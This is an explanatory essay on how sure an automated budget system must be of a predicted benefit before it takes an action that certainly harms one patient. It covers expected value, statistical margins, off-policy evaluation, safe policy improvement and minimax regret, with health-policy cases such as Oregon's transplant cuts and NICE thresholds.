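# How confident an AI must be before it harms a few to benefit many

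## The decision and how its benefit is estimated

Governments, hospitals and companies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who gets money or treatment. Some of these decisions harm one person or a small group but bring a larger total benefit to many others. The harm is often almost certain. The benefit is usually a statistical model's prediction from past records, and nobody can name the people who would benefit. The ethics and safety of artificial intelligence include the question of how sure a system must be of that prediction before it acts, but most of the material for answering it comes from statistics, health economics and moral philosophy.

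The question is becoming more practical. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a transition from human to AI-based decision-making that is already under way and will probably speed up. People have for years used simpler formulas to make decisions that harm a few to benefit many, including one that ranks patients for donor livers.

### One patient and a screening programme

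Suppose a health region uses an AI to allocate its budget. The system proposes to stop paying for a drug that one known patient will die without, and to spend the money on a cancer screening programme instead. From past records, it estimates that the programme would save three lives, with a standard error of two. The programme ranked best of the ten plans it compared.

The case is invented, but Oregon made a similar decision in 1987, when it stopped paying for bone marrow, heart, liver and pancreas transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Transplant for Coby* (1987), about $2.2 million would have covered an estimated 34 transplants that year. The welfare agency moved the money into four programmes that served more people, including one to give 1,500 women prenatal care. John Kitzhaber, a state politician who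 later became governor, recalls in Willamette Week's *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (2026) that the cut was "pretty much unreported and uncontroversial" until a boy with leukaemia, Coby Howard, needed a transplant. Coby died that December, aged seven.

Even there, the harm was less certain than it looked on television. His mother understood that a transplant would give him a 50% chance of living, but a doctor at the hospital that would have performed it put the chance closer to 20%. His leukaemia also returned before he died, which forced the doctors to postpone the operation. The budget example is designed to avoid that doubt, because the patient already receives a drug that works and will die if the payments stop.

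### Expected value and standard error

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If one life counts as one unit, the patient's death, which is the concentrated harm, counts as minus one because it is nearly certain. The aggregate gain is plus three, so the total is plus two. That gain can be spread across many people who are in no special danger today. If the programme screens 30,000 people and lowers each one's chance of dying of the cancer by one in ten thousand, the expected number of lives saved is three.

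The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. If the region repeatedly collected fresh records of the same kind and redid the calculation each time, the estimates would have a standard deviation of two lives. The usual rule of thumb is to take about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which makes the records compatible with anything from one life lost to seven saved. One life saved, the point at which the programme only makes up for the patient's death, is well inside that range.

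The standard error covers only sampling luck. It does not account for how the records came about or for the choice among ten plans, which favours plans with lucky estimates (the optimizer's curse). As *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) notes, a policy looks better than it is when the same sample is used to fit and score it.

### Harm compared with what

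Calling the patient's death a harm presupposes a baseline, the action or policy against which harm and gain are measured. Here the baseline is current practice, in which the region pays for the drug and runs no programme. If the region had instead never funded either and had new money to spend, choosing the programme would deny the patient a benefit rather than take one away. He would still die, and the two options would still differ by two lives. The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal to anyone who thinks causing a loss is worse than failing to prevent one, but not to someone who only compares totals.

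English drug policy shows the same trade in reverse, because funding a new drug for some patients takes money from the care of others. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new drugs the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the new drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 produced about 3.75 million quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. If the NHS produces a QALY for every £15,000 it spends on existing services, the same money would have produced about 5 million. The loss can be much larger relative to the gain for very costly drugs against rare diseases, which the budget patient's drug resembles. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* estimates that other patients lose 6 to 60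 QALYs for each one gained from such drugs.

In these cases, the patients who receive the drug are known, but those who lose out are only inferred from a calculation. *There is no evidence that NICE approvals cause harm* (Academic Health Economists' Blog, 2025) criticises the study by Naci and colleagues on this ground. It argues that once the analysts assume £15,000 per QALY, any drug that costs more than that counts as harmful, whether or not anyone has observed a patient who lost out. The objection fairly describes the method, but it would apply equally to the three lives in the budget example, which also come from a model.

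### What nobody observes

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes, which are what would happen to the same person under each available action. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, write the outcome without treatment as Y(0) and the outcome with it as Y(1), and define the effect on that person as Y(1) − Y(0). A person either gets the treatment or does not, so at most one of the two outcomes can be observed. The statistician Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference".

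There is little doubt that the drug helps the patient, because he is alive on it and doctors know what happens to people with his disease who go without it. It is harder to tell whether screening helped a woman who had a small tumour found and removed and is alive ten years later. She may owe her life to the programme, but she may also have had a tumour that would never have killed her, or one that doctors would have caught in time without screening. Her medical history cannot settle which. *What is the point* explains that the survival curves of mammography trials also leave the benefit unclear, because analysts cannot tell from them whether screening cures a few women outright or slightly prolongs the lives of many.

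Kallus (2022) makes this point precise in *What's the Harm?*. If each person's outcomes with and without a treatment are independent coin flips, the average effect is zero, yet a quarter of people would do well without the treatment and badly with it. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it without further assumptions. The average effect is identifiable from a randomized experiment, but the fraction of people harmed generally isn't, because the experiment never shows both outcomes for the same person. A programme that saves three lives on balance might save three and kill nobody, or save ten and kill seven through unnecessary operations.

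Kallus proves that there are exceptions. The fraction harmed can be identified if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the outcome under one of the two options never varies. The budget patient's case meets this condition because people with his disease always die without the drug. Data could therefore show, in principle, how many such patients withdrawing the drug would kill. But no amount of the same kind of data would show which of the 30,000 the programme saved, or even how many people it harmed.

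This holds for very large numbers too. In July 2026, Cross, Claxton and Hill estimated in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* that a deal under which the NHS pays more for new medicines would lead to roughly 229,000 excess deaths by 2036. Even if they are right, nobody will ever be able to list the people who died because of the deal.

People disagree about whether it should matter that one victim's identity is known. Philosophers call the pull towards helping a person in visible danger the rule of rescue. Sinclair (2021), in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, cites an estimate that a budget which buys 10 QALYs of kidney dialysis would buy 1,197 through stop-smoking campaigns, yet everyone who needs dialysis gets it. He doubts that this is justified by the patients being known. It seems unfair for a funding panel to treat a patient it has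 met better than a clinically identical patient it hasn't. *Rationing and life-saving treatments* (2001) considers six reasons for favouring known patients and rejects them all. But Sinclair does think that a high risk of early death matters. The budget patient would still differ in this respect if nobody knew who he was, because his risk is close to 100%, while the programme changes each screened person's risk by a hundredth of a percent.

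### Estimating a policy that nobody has tried

The region can't test its new budget by adopting it, since that would mean stopping the drug. Jiang and Li (2016) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that running a policy to see how well it does may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. A policy here is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that an old one generated. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) lists budget allocation among the uses of off-policy evaluation, along with medication and recommendation.

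The basic method is importance weighting. Take each past outcome and multiply it by the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy had of choosing it. Then average. In the form that Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use, with slightly different symbols:

V = (1/n) × Σ [ new(a | x) / old(a | x) ] × r

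Here x is the situation in a record, a is the action, r is the outcome, n is the number of records, and Σ means adding up over all of them. The ratio corrects for the old and new policies taking actions at different rates. If the old policy took an action half as often as the new one would, each appearance of that action in the records counts double. Algebraically, the old policy produces action a with probability old(a | x), and the ratio divides by that same probability, leaving only new(a | x). Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that the estimate is therefore right on average, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one would take. They add that companies use the method for one-step decisions. When a policy acts many times in a row, the ratios multiply, and the estimate can become too noisy to be useful.

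In a small worked example, the region has three districts, one with an older population and two with younger ones, and records from two past screening rounds. In each round, a lottery decided where the mobile screening units went, with a 0.5 chance of one going to the older district and a 0.25 chance for each younger district. The proposed programme would always send a unit to the older district and would give each younger one a 0.5 chance. The outcome is the number of deaths from the cancer over the next ten years, so lower is better.

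| Record | District | Unit sent? | Old probability of that action | New probability of that action | Weight | Deaths | Weight × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | Older | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | Younger | Yes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Younger | No | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Younger | No | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | Younger | No | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 6 | 4 |

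The six records contain 28 deaths under the old policy, or 4.67 per record. The weighted deaths total 22, or 3.67 per record. That is one fewer death per district, or three fewer across the region, for each round of screening.

The estimate depends heavily on record 1, which counts twice, while record 2 is excluded because the new policy would never leave the older district without a unit. If record 1 had eight deaths instead of five, the estimate would fall from three lives to one and a half. Six records are far too few. The standard error is nearly six lives, and the region would need about fifty records with the same scatter to reduce it to two. Running the programme would not resolve the uncertainty quickly either. The region averages 14 deaths after each round, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by almost four, so a drop of three could easily be luck.

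### Overlap and confounding

Importance weighting gives the right answer on average only under two conditions. One is overlap, which means that past data must contain every action the new policy would take, in similar cases. Suppose the old policy had never sent a unit to a younger district. The formula would then have no records of screening there, so those cases would add nothing to the sum. Since the sum counts deaths, this amounts to assuming that screening in younger districts prevents every death. The programme would look much better than it is, and the error could not be detected from the calculation alone.

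Overlap can also exist when the data contain few records of the actions the new policy would take. Douglas and colleagues simulated a choice among 10,000 possible actions, where the new policy would use only the ten best. In their simulation, 1,000 records from an old policy that concentrated on ten promising actions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from one that chose among all 10,000 at random.

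The other condition is that there is no hidden confounding. Confounding is distortion caused by a factor that influences both the past choice of action and the outcome. An analyst can correct for the factor by comparing cases in which it is the same, but if the records omit it, the estimate goes wrong. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who chooses treatment based partly on the chart and partly on an unrecorded intuition about the patient. Patients who got the treatment may then do better because they were already stronger, as the doctor had sensed.

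A lottery with known odds assigned the units in the table, which rules this out. Real budget records seldom come from lotteries. Suppose officials had sent the unit to the older district in the round when its hospital had just hired a good cancer surgeon. The surgeon could then account for the whole difference between the five deaths with the unit and the nine without it, and the screening might have saved nobody. More records of this kind would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. The analyst also cannot rule out such a cause from the data alone. Cinelli and colleagues stress that assumptions that no such cause is present are untestable by nature and rest on knowledge of the field.

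The prediction that the patient will die is based on what doctors know about his disease and depends on none of this. The system must therefore weigh a loss it can be nearly sure of against an estimated gain that could be wrong for reasons the estimate's standard error does not reflect. There are five main answers to how sure of the gain it must be.

- It should follow the corrected expected value: adjust the estimate of three lives for known sources of error, and move the money if what remains is greater than one.
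- It should demand a statistical margin, and act only if a cautious figure, set low enough that the true gain would rarely fall beneath it, still exceeds the one death.
- It should weigh inflicted harm more heavily, multiplying the patient's death by a harm weight greater than one before comparing it with the lives saved.
- It should refuse some trades at any odds, and if withdrawing a life-saving drug is one of them, the number of lives that screening would save does not enter into it.
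- It should leave the decision to a human, so that the payments continue until an authorized person has looked at the proposal and signed it off.

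## The view that corrected expected benefit is enough

On this view, once the corrected gain exceeds the loss, the region needs no further confidence before it moves the money. The people whose cancers the programme would catch have as much to lose as the patient on the drug, because they will die without screening as surely as the patient will without the drug.

### The break-even rule

In the simplest case, the harm H is certain, and the gain is B with probability p and otherwise nothing. The expected gain is then p × B, and acting does more good than harm on average if

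p × B > H, which is the same as p > H / B

Here H is one life. If the programme saves three lives when it works and none when it fails, the region should act once the chance that it works is above one in three. If it could save a hundred, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. The rule has no minimum level of confidence. It also covers uncertain harms. If Coby Howard's chance with a transplant was 20%, refusing it would count as a loss of 0.2 lives, and a programme that might save three would need only a one in fifteen chance of working.

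The best-looking of ten plans probably looks best partly because of luck, so the raw estimate of three lives should be corrected before it goes into the rule. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proposes a correction that accounts for what one expected before seeing the data. Suppose the correction halves the estimate to 1.5 lives. That is still more than one, so the region should stop paying for the drug and start screening.

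An expected gain of 1.5 lives could be a 50% chance of saving three, which leaves an even chance that the patient dies and the programme saves nobody. This sounds reckless for a single decision, but much less so for a long series of them. If the region faced 100 unconnected choices like this and acted every time, 100 patients would die and the programmes would save about 150 people, give or take 15. The chance that they would save fewer than 100 is well under one in a thousand. An official who turned down every plan because it might fail would almost certainly let more people die than one who approved them all.

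### Required confidence as a ratio of losses

Anyone who wants more certainty than the break-even rule requires is also making a claim about which mistakes are worse. The best-known example comes from criminal law. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of lecture notes, explains a formula that the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed in 1968. If P is the probability that the defendant is guilty, Dg is how bad it is to acquit a guilty person, and Di is how bad it is to convict an innocent one, a juror should convict if

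P × Dg > (1 − P) × Di, which is the same as P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

According to an old maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to prison. If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, then Dg/Di is 0.1 and the juror should convict if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the usual standard in civil cases. Conversely, a juror who insists on 95% treats a false conviction as 19 times as bad as a false acquittal, and one who insists on 99.5% treats it as 199 times as bad. Kaplan thought the right threshold varied with the crime and even with the defendant, which was one of his reasons for not giving jurors a number.

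The budget decision fits the same formula. If the programme fails, acting loses one life. If it works, refusing loses a net two lives, because three people die of cancer and one patient stays alive. Refusing wrongly is therefore twice as bad as acting wrongly, and the threshold is again 1/(1 + 2), or one in three. An official who wanted to be 95% sure would be treating acting wrongly as 19 times as bad as refusing wrongly. Since refusing wrongly loses twice as many lives, each life lost by acting would have to count 38 times as much as a life lost by refusing.

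Significance tests also imply ratios of this kind. A test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of approving a treatment that is no better than the current one. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, considers a decision-maker who wants to minimize the worst possible average loss. A 5% test suits that decision-maker only if any wrong approval is 19 times as bad as any wrong rejection. If big mistakes count for more than small ones, the ratio has to be 102. For a 1% test, the two ratios are 99 and 970. Ordinary loss aversion cannot explain such high ratios, because someone who weighs losses three times as heavily as gains would choose a 34% test.

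Someone can still sincerely believe in a ratio of 19 or 102, but they then have a specific claim to defend. Agreement may be hard to reach. *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* reports that, after more than half a century of work, legal scholars still disagree about the relative value of the four possible trial outcomes (convicting or acquitting a guilty or innocent person) and even about which equation to use.

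### Thresholds for drug trials

Drug regulators usually set the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work at 2.5%, however serious the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimate what rate the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would use to minimize expected harm. Their estimates are 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which would make the usual standard too strict, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which would make it too lax.

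In the 2015 working paper behind these results, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo rate the harm each mistake does per patient, from zero for no loss of health to one for death. They rate approving a useless drug at 0.07, the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment. They rate rejecting an effective one at the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and years lived with disability. They add the harm done during the trial, when some patients take a useless drug or everyone waits for a good one, and assume a 50% chance that the drug works. They then find the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

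| Disease | Severity | Patients in each arm of the trial | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, missing an effective drug is about ten times as bad per patient as approving a useless one. If 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 effective ones were each tested in a trial of the size in the table, the regulator would approve 279 of the useless drugs and reject 12 of the effective ones with the 27.9% threshold. With the 2.5% threshold, it would approve only 25 useless drugs but reject about 190 effective ones. Weighted by the harms above, the mistakes total about 28 with the looser threshold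 and 137 with the standard one.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the full severity of the disease as the loss whenever the regulator rejects an effective drug, although the effective drug in their model has only a small effect. If such a drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, their formula would put the best rate of approving useless drugs at about 3.6% instead of 27.9%. They also report that raising the initial chance that a drug works from 50% to 60% lifts that rate from 27.9% to 51.2%. Under either change, the regulator should still require less proof when a missed treatment would have helped more, relative to its side effects.

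Regulators have been slow to adopt this approach. The FDA has issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new data with earlier information. But according to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first method the guidance proposes for deciding whether a trial has succeeded is still to fix the rate of false approvals.

### What refusing costs

The main argument against adding a margin is that it counts the same uncertainty twice. The screening estimate fell from three lives to 1.5 because the data were noisy. With perfect data showing a gain of three, the region could have used the full figure. If it then rejects 1.5 as too close to one because the estimate is uncertain, it penalizes the programme again for noise the correction already accounted for. A rule that required a corrected gain of at least two lives would block the plan, and would lose half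 a life on average each time such a plan came up.

People have good reason to turn down some bets with a positive expected value. A homeowner might refuse to bet her house on a coin flip that could win her two more, because losing her only home would hurt her more than two extra houses would help. Saving lives is different because the third person saved has as much to gain as the first. A health service therefore has less reason than a homeowner to avoid risk, at least when the number of lives at stake is small compared with the population it serves.

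A margin also favours whatever the region already does. Suppose it had started with the screening programme and someone proposed cancelling it to pay for the drug. The same demand for strong evidence would now protect the screening. Two regions with identical patients and data could then make opposite choices forever because they started differently. Tetenov cites a 1945 argument by Herbert Simon that someone who has to choose now should take the option the evidence favours, even slightly. In *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, Manski and Tetenov apply a similar idea to COVID-19 trials. They show that, given how those trials were designed, choosing the treatment with the better average result would come much closer to the best possible outcome than relying on significance tests.

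The people who lose from delay are easy to overlook. In the appraisals that Naci and colleagues studied, the median cancer drug cost £30,000 per QALY. They put the figure for existing services at £15,000, so by their estimate the NHS gave up two QALYs for each one that such a drug provided. NICE has since raised the amount it will pay. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports the drug industry's estimate of how many patients gain. By the same £15,000 figure, other patients, whom no trade association counts, lose more than these patients gain whenever the NHS pays more than that per QALY.

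Tetenov offers one good reason for a strict threshold. Drug companies may know that a product is useless and test it anyway, hoping for a lucky result. Such a trial is worth running if the error rate, meaning the chance that a useless drug is approved, multiplied by the profit from approval exceeds the trial's cost. To deter these trials, the regulator should keep the error rate below the cost divided by the profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) puts the cost of a late-stage trial at $200 million. The error rate would then have to stay below 2.5% if approval were worth $8 billion, but only below 20% if it were worth $1 billion. The paper suggests that the FDA might therefore use looser thresholds for less lucrative drugs.

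A supporter of expected value can accept all of this, because the threshold's consequences include its effect on which drugs companies submit. A similar effect would matter for the budget if a company selling screening equipment had supplied the estimate, but it gives no reason for a margin when nobody who prepared the plan stands to profit from it.

### Errors that the model leaves out

The double-counting argument works only for errors the correction accounts for. A correction for noise would not reveal hidden confounding, such as the new surgeon who might explain the whole fall in deaths. An AI working from such records could report a high probability that was wrong.

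This also weakens the argument from 100 decisions, which assumed that the errors were unconnected. If the same model produced all 100 estimates from the same flawed records, they could all be too high. Suppose each decision actually saved an average of 0.75 lives instead of 1.5. Acting every time would then kill 100 patients to save about 75 people, and people in the region might never find out.

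The natural reply is to include this doubt in the expected value. Suppose the region thinks there is a one in five chance that its records are so misleading that screening would save nobody. The expected gain falls to 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2 lives, which still exceeds the harm. At one in three, the gain only equals the harm. If misleading records would instead mean that the programme kills one person on balance through unnecessary operations, a one in five chance is enough to reduce the gain to one life. A region with stronger doubts should keep paying for the drug, or first ask someone who knows the local hospitals, if the mistake this might prevent is worse than the cost of asking.

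This is a fair reply, but the "one in five" is a judgement that can't be calculated from the records. In the budget case, a modest change in that judgement reverses the decision. But with a corrected gain of 30 lives, the region would have to be about 97% sure that the programme was useless before refusing. Expected value is therefore a much better guide when the gain is many times the harm than when the two are close.

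### Who bears the loss

Adding up lives also leaves out that the patient gets nothing in return for his death. Drug approval is easier to defend in this respect, because the people with pancreatic cancer who risk getting a useless drug could also benefit from a good one. Even with drugs, Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that a small benefit to many patients may come with devastating consequences for a few.

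Many people are unwilling to go by total benefit alone. Oregon tried to rank its health services purely by cost-effectiveness. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* reports that the state had to reorder the list substantially because policymakers and the public wanted potentially life-saving treatments, such as removing an appendix, ranked above more cost-effective ones, such as capping teeth.

Supporters of expected value reply that refusing the plan also leaves somebody with a loss. MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes criminal trials from civil ones. A criminal court that acquits for lack of evidence doesn't have to punish anyone else, but when a civil court denies compensation for lack of evidence, the injured person bears the loss. A fixed health budget is more like the civil case. When the region keeps paying for the drug, an expected 1.5 people die of cancers that screening would have caught,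 and they get nothing in return either. Critics can still object that the region would be taking the patient's treatment away but only failing to help the others, or that no single screened person has a claim as strong as his.

The rule can accommodate some of this disagreement, because it doesn't require every loss to count equally. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patient representatives put numbers on the two kinds of mistake, while FDA officials keep the final decision so that no group can manipulate the result. Tribe argues in *Trial by Mathematics* that even if mathematical methods made trials much more accurate, they would conflict too much with other important values for courts to use them generally. A health service that published the most it would spend to save a patient's life might lose some of the public's trust. A supporter of the rule would want to include that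 loss in the calculation, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure it.

Even if the region leaves the number unstated, though, it must still either pay for the drug or stop. With an expected gain of 1.5 lives, keeping the patient on the drug makes sense only if his death counts at least 1.5 times as much as the death of someone screening would have saved.

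## The view that the benefit must clear a statistical margin

On this view, the region should move the money only if a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the gain still exceeds the harm. The usual choice is a lower confidence bound, a figure set far enough below the estimate that it rarely exceeds the true gain. If the errors follow a bell curve, going down 1.645 standard errors gives a figure that is too high only 5% of the time. For the screening programme, that figure is

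3 − 1.645 × 2 = −0.29

That is less than one life, so the region keeps paying for the drug. If the estimate stayed at three lives as more records came in, the plan would pass once the standard error fell to about 1.2. The region would need about 2.7 times as many records, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number.

### The case for a margin

A margin makes it less likely that the patient dies without saving anyone. Suppose the programme would save nobody. With a standard error of two, chance alone would produce a raw estimate above two lives about 16% of the time. The corrected expected value, which is half the raw estimate, would then favour the plan. The lower bound would exceed one life only if the raw estimate were above 4.3, which would happen less than 2% of the time.

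Supporters of expected value object that a margin counts the same uncertainty twice. That is true if the region shrinks the estimate and then subtracts a margin, but the bound above subtracts the margin from the raw estimate of three lives. The correction's weakness is that, unlike the bound, it depends on what the region expected before it saw the records. Halving the estimate is right if plans of this kind typically save or cost about two lives. If they typically save or cost about one, the same formula reduces three lives to 0.6, and the plan fails. A region that has never run a similar plan has little basis for choosing between these assumptions.

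The drug's record may also justify some deference to current practice. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* notes that one might reasonably put the burden of proof on a new treatment when doctors know that standard care works well. It rejects that argument for COVID-19 because nobody had shown that standard care worked well, but the budget patient is alive because of his drug. The argument that the region should wait because his death would be irreversible is less convincing, since any cancer deaths that screening would have prevented in the meantime are irreversible too.

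### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a procedure that uses the lower bound to find a better policy from old records. The user chooses a floor, such as the performance of the current policy, and an acceptable chance of falling below it, such as 5%. The procedure then has four steps.

1. Put a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
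2. Search the training set for the policy that should perform best among those likely to pass the test. This policy is the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set, using importance weighting to correct for the old policy's choices.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays.

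The reason for splitting the records is that each extra test adds another chance of passing a plan by mistake. If the region tested ten plans that each saved exactly one life, and the errors were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. The region could guard against this by allowing each plan only a 0.5% chance of error, but the screening plan would then need about 6.6 times the current data to pass if its estimate stayed the same. If the region instead used a fifth of the records to pick one plan and the rest to test it, 3.4 times the current data would be enough, but that fifth may point to the wrong plan.

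In the district example, actions that the old policy never took would make the programme look too good. Here they make a new policy look too bad, because Thomas and colleagues score results from zero to one, where higher is better. A region that used this method should therefore count survivors instead of deaths.

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing the bound. The strictest makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Its 95% bound was never too high in 100,000 simulated trials at each sample size, so it was much more cautious than the user had asked for. A t-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve, came closer to the intended 5% error rate as the samples grew. A bootstrap, which redraws the data 2,000 times to see how much the average varies, stayed near 5% at every sample size.

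This caution requires more data. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the algorithm never changed the policy when it used the strictest bound and had only 50 past attempts to learn from. It found an improvement with 900 attempts, and with 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. In repeated runs, the procedure wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car, and never in a grid task or an advertising task with real company data.

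Repeated use weakens the guarantee. The original paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy at no more than twice the error rate for a single round, regardless of the number of rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to the error rate multiplied by the number of rounds. At 5% per round, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. A region that expected to make 20 such decisions and wanted at most a 5% chance of any mistake would have to allow only 0.25% for each. Its margin would grow from 1.645 standard errors to about 2.8.

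### Changing only what the records support

A single pass-or-fail test can reject a whole plan because one part of it has too few records. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a method that keeps the old policy in those parts. It counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a chosen threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability of taking that action. Otherwise it can favour the action with the best estimated result. For example, if a mobile screening unit had rarely gone to a younger district, the region would still send one there a quarter of the time and could change only what it did in the older district.

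With high probability, the new policy is provably at most slightly worse than the old one. The possible loss is an error term minus the improvement predicted from the data. Quadrupling the threshold halves the error term but also makes the new policy copy the old one more often.

The main experiment used a five-by-five grid, in which a simulated agent moves towards a goal but sometimes slips in the wrong direction. The researchers did 100,000 runs in total, each time generating records, training a policy on them and measuring how well it did. Ordinary learning beat the old policy on average, but its worst 1% of runs were far worse than the old policy, at times even with large datasets. The old policy had tried some actions only once or twice, and ordinary learning overestimated those that happened to turn out well. The best performer in the worst 1% of runs was a looser version of baseline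 bootstrapping, which can take a rarely recorded action less often than the old policy did, but not more often. It outperformed the old policy even in those runs, although it has no formal guarantee.

How much the caution helped depended on the old policy. In randomly generated environments with a poor old policy, ordinary learning was safe and did better on average, while baseline bootstrapping was too conservative when records were few. With a very good old policy, only baseline bootstrapping was safe in the worst 1% of runs. In a simulated helicopter task, ordinary deep learning did worse than the old policy on average and got the lowest possible score in its worst 10% of runs. Baseline bootstrapping beat the old policy both on average and in the worst 10% of runs once the threshold was at least eight.

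These results weaken the argument from the drug's good record. An old policy is good in this sense if it is hard to improve on. The drug clearly works, but that doesn't show that paying for it is close to the best use of the money.

The method also requires the probability of each choice under the old policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a softer version that found better policies in experiments but has a weaker guarantee. The paper notes that both versions assume these probabilities are known. Officials who made past budget decisions case by case are unlikely to have written them down.

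*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines partial changes with a final test. Its method first finds all the policies that look nearly as good as the best one. It follows these policies where they agree about a person and keeps current practice where they don't. It then adopts the result only if separate records give a lower bound on the improvement that is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method kept the error rate at or below 5%. With 1,000 records or more, it found improvements more often than the procedure of Thomas and colleagues, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer, testing only the policy with the best estimate worked better.

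*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The rule departs from the default of generating a single answer only if the lower bound on the improvement is positive, and the bounds hold for all the options at once. The paper proves that the rule becomes less conservative as the data grow, until it does as well as the best option on the list.

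Partial changes help less when the harm can't be divided. The region might limit screening to the age groups that every promising plan would include, but it would still have to stop the patient's drug to pay for the screening. The smaller programme would save fewer lives, and those would have to outweigh the same death.

### Minimax regret

A confidence bound depends on knowing how likely errors of different sizes are. This is possible for sampling error, but nobody can calculate the chance that a new surgeon explains the fall in deaths. For decisions like this, the economist Charles Manski proposes a rule called minimax regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) defines the regret of an action as how far it falls short of the best available action, given how the world really is. The decision-maker lists everything that could credibly be true, finds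 each action's largest regret across those possibilities, and picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose the region can estimate only that the programme would save between −1 and 7 lives, where −1 means that it kills one more person than it saves.

| Choice | Regret if the programme saves −1 | Regret if the programme saves 7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start screening and stop the drug | 2 | 0 | 2 |
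| Keep paying for the drug | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Minimax regret favours screening. Worst-case choice, or maximin, compares actions only by their worst results. Screening could lead to two more deaths than current practice, and keeping the drug would add none, so maximin favours the drug, even if screening might save 7,000 people. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the criticism that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic and can lead to pathological decisions.

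Minimax regret therefore gives only limited support to a margin. With the harm fixed at one life, it favours screening whenever the middle of the credible range is above one. It supports more caution if hidden causes are likely to have made the programme look better than it is. The range might then run from −4 to 5 lives saved. The largest regret would be five lives for screening and four for the drug, so the region should keep the drug.

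The result also depends on which possibilities count as credible. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) describes minimax as the most widely used approach in the theory of policy choice, but reports a common complaint that its worst cases can be implausible. If no expert in the field believes screening could kill more people than it saves, the range shouldn't start at −1.

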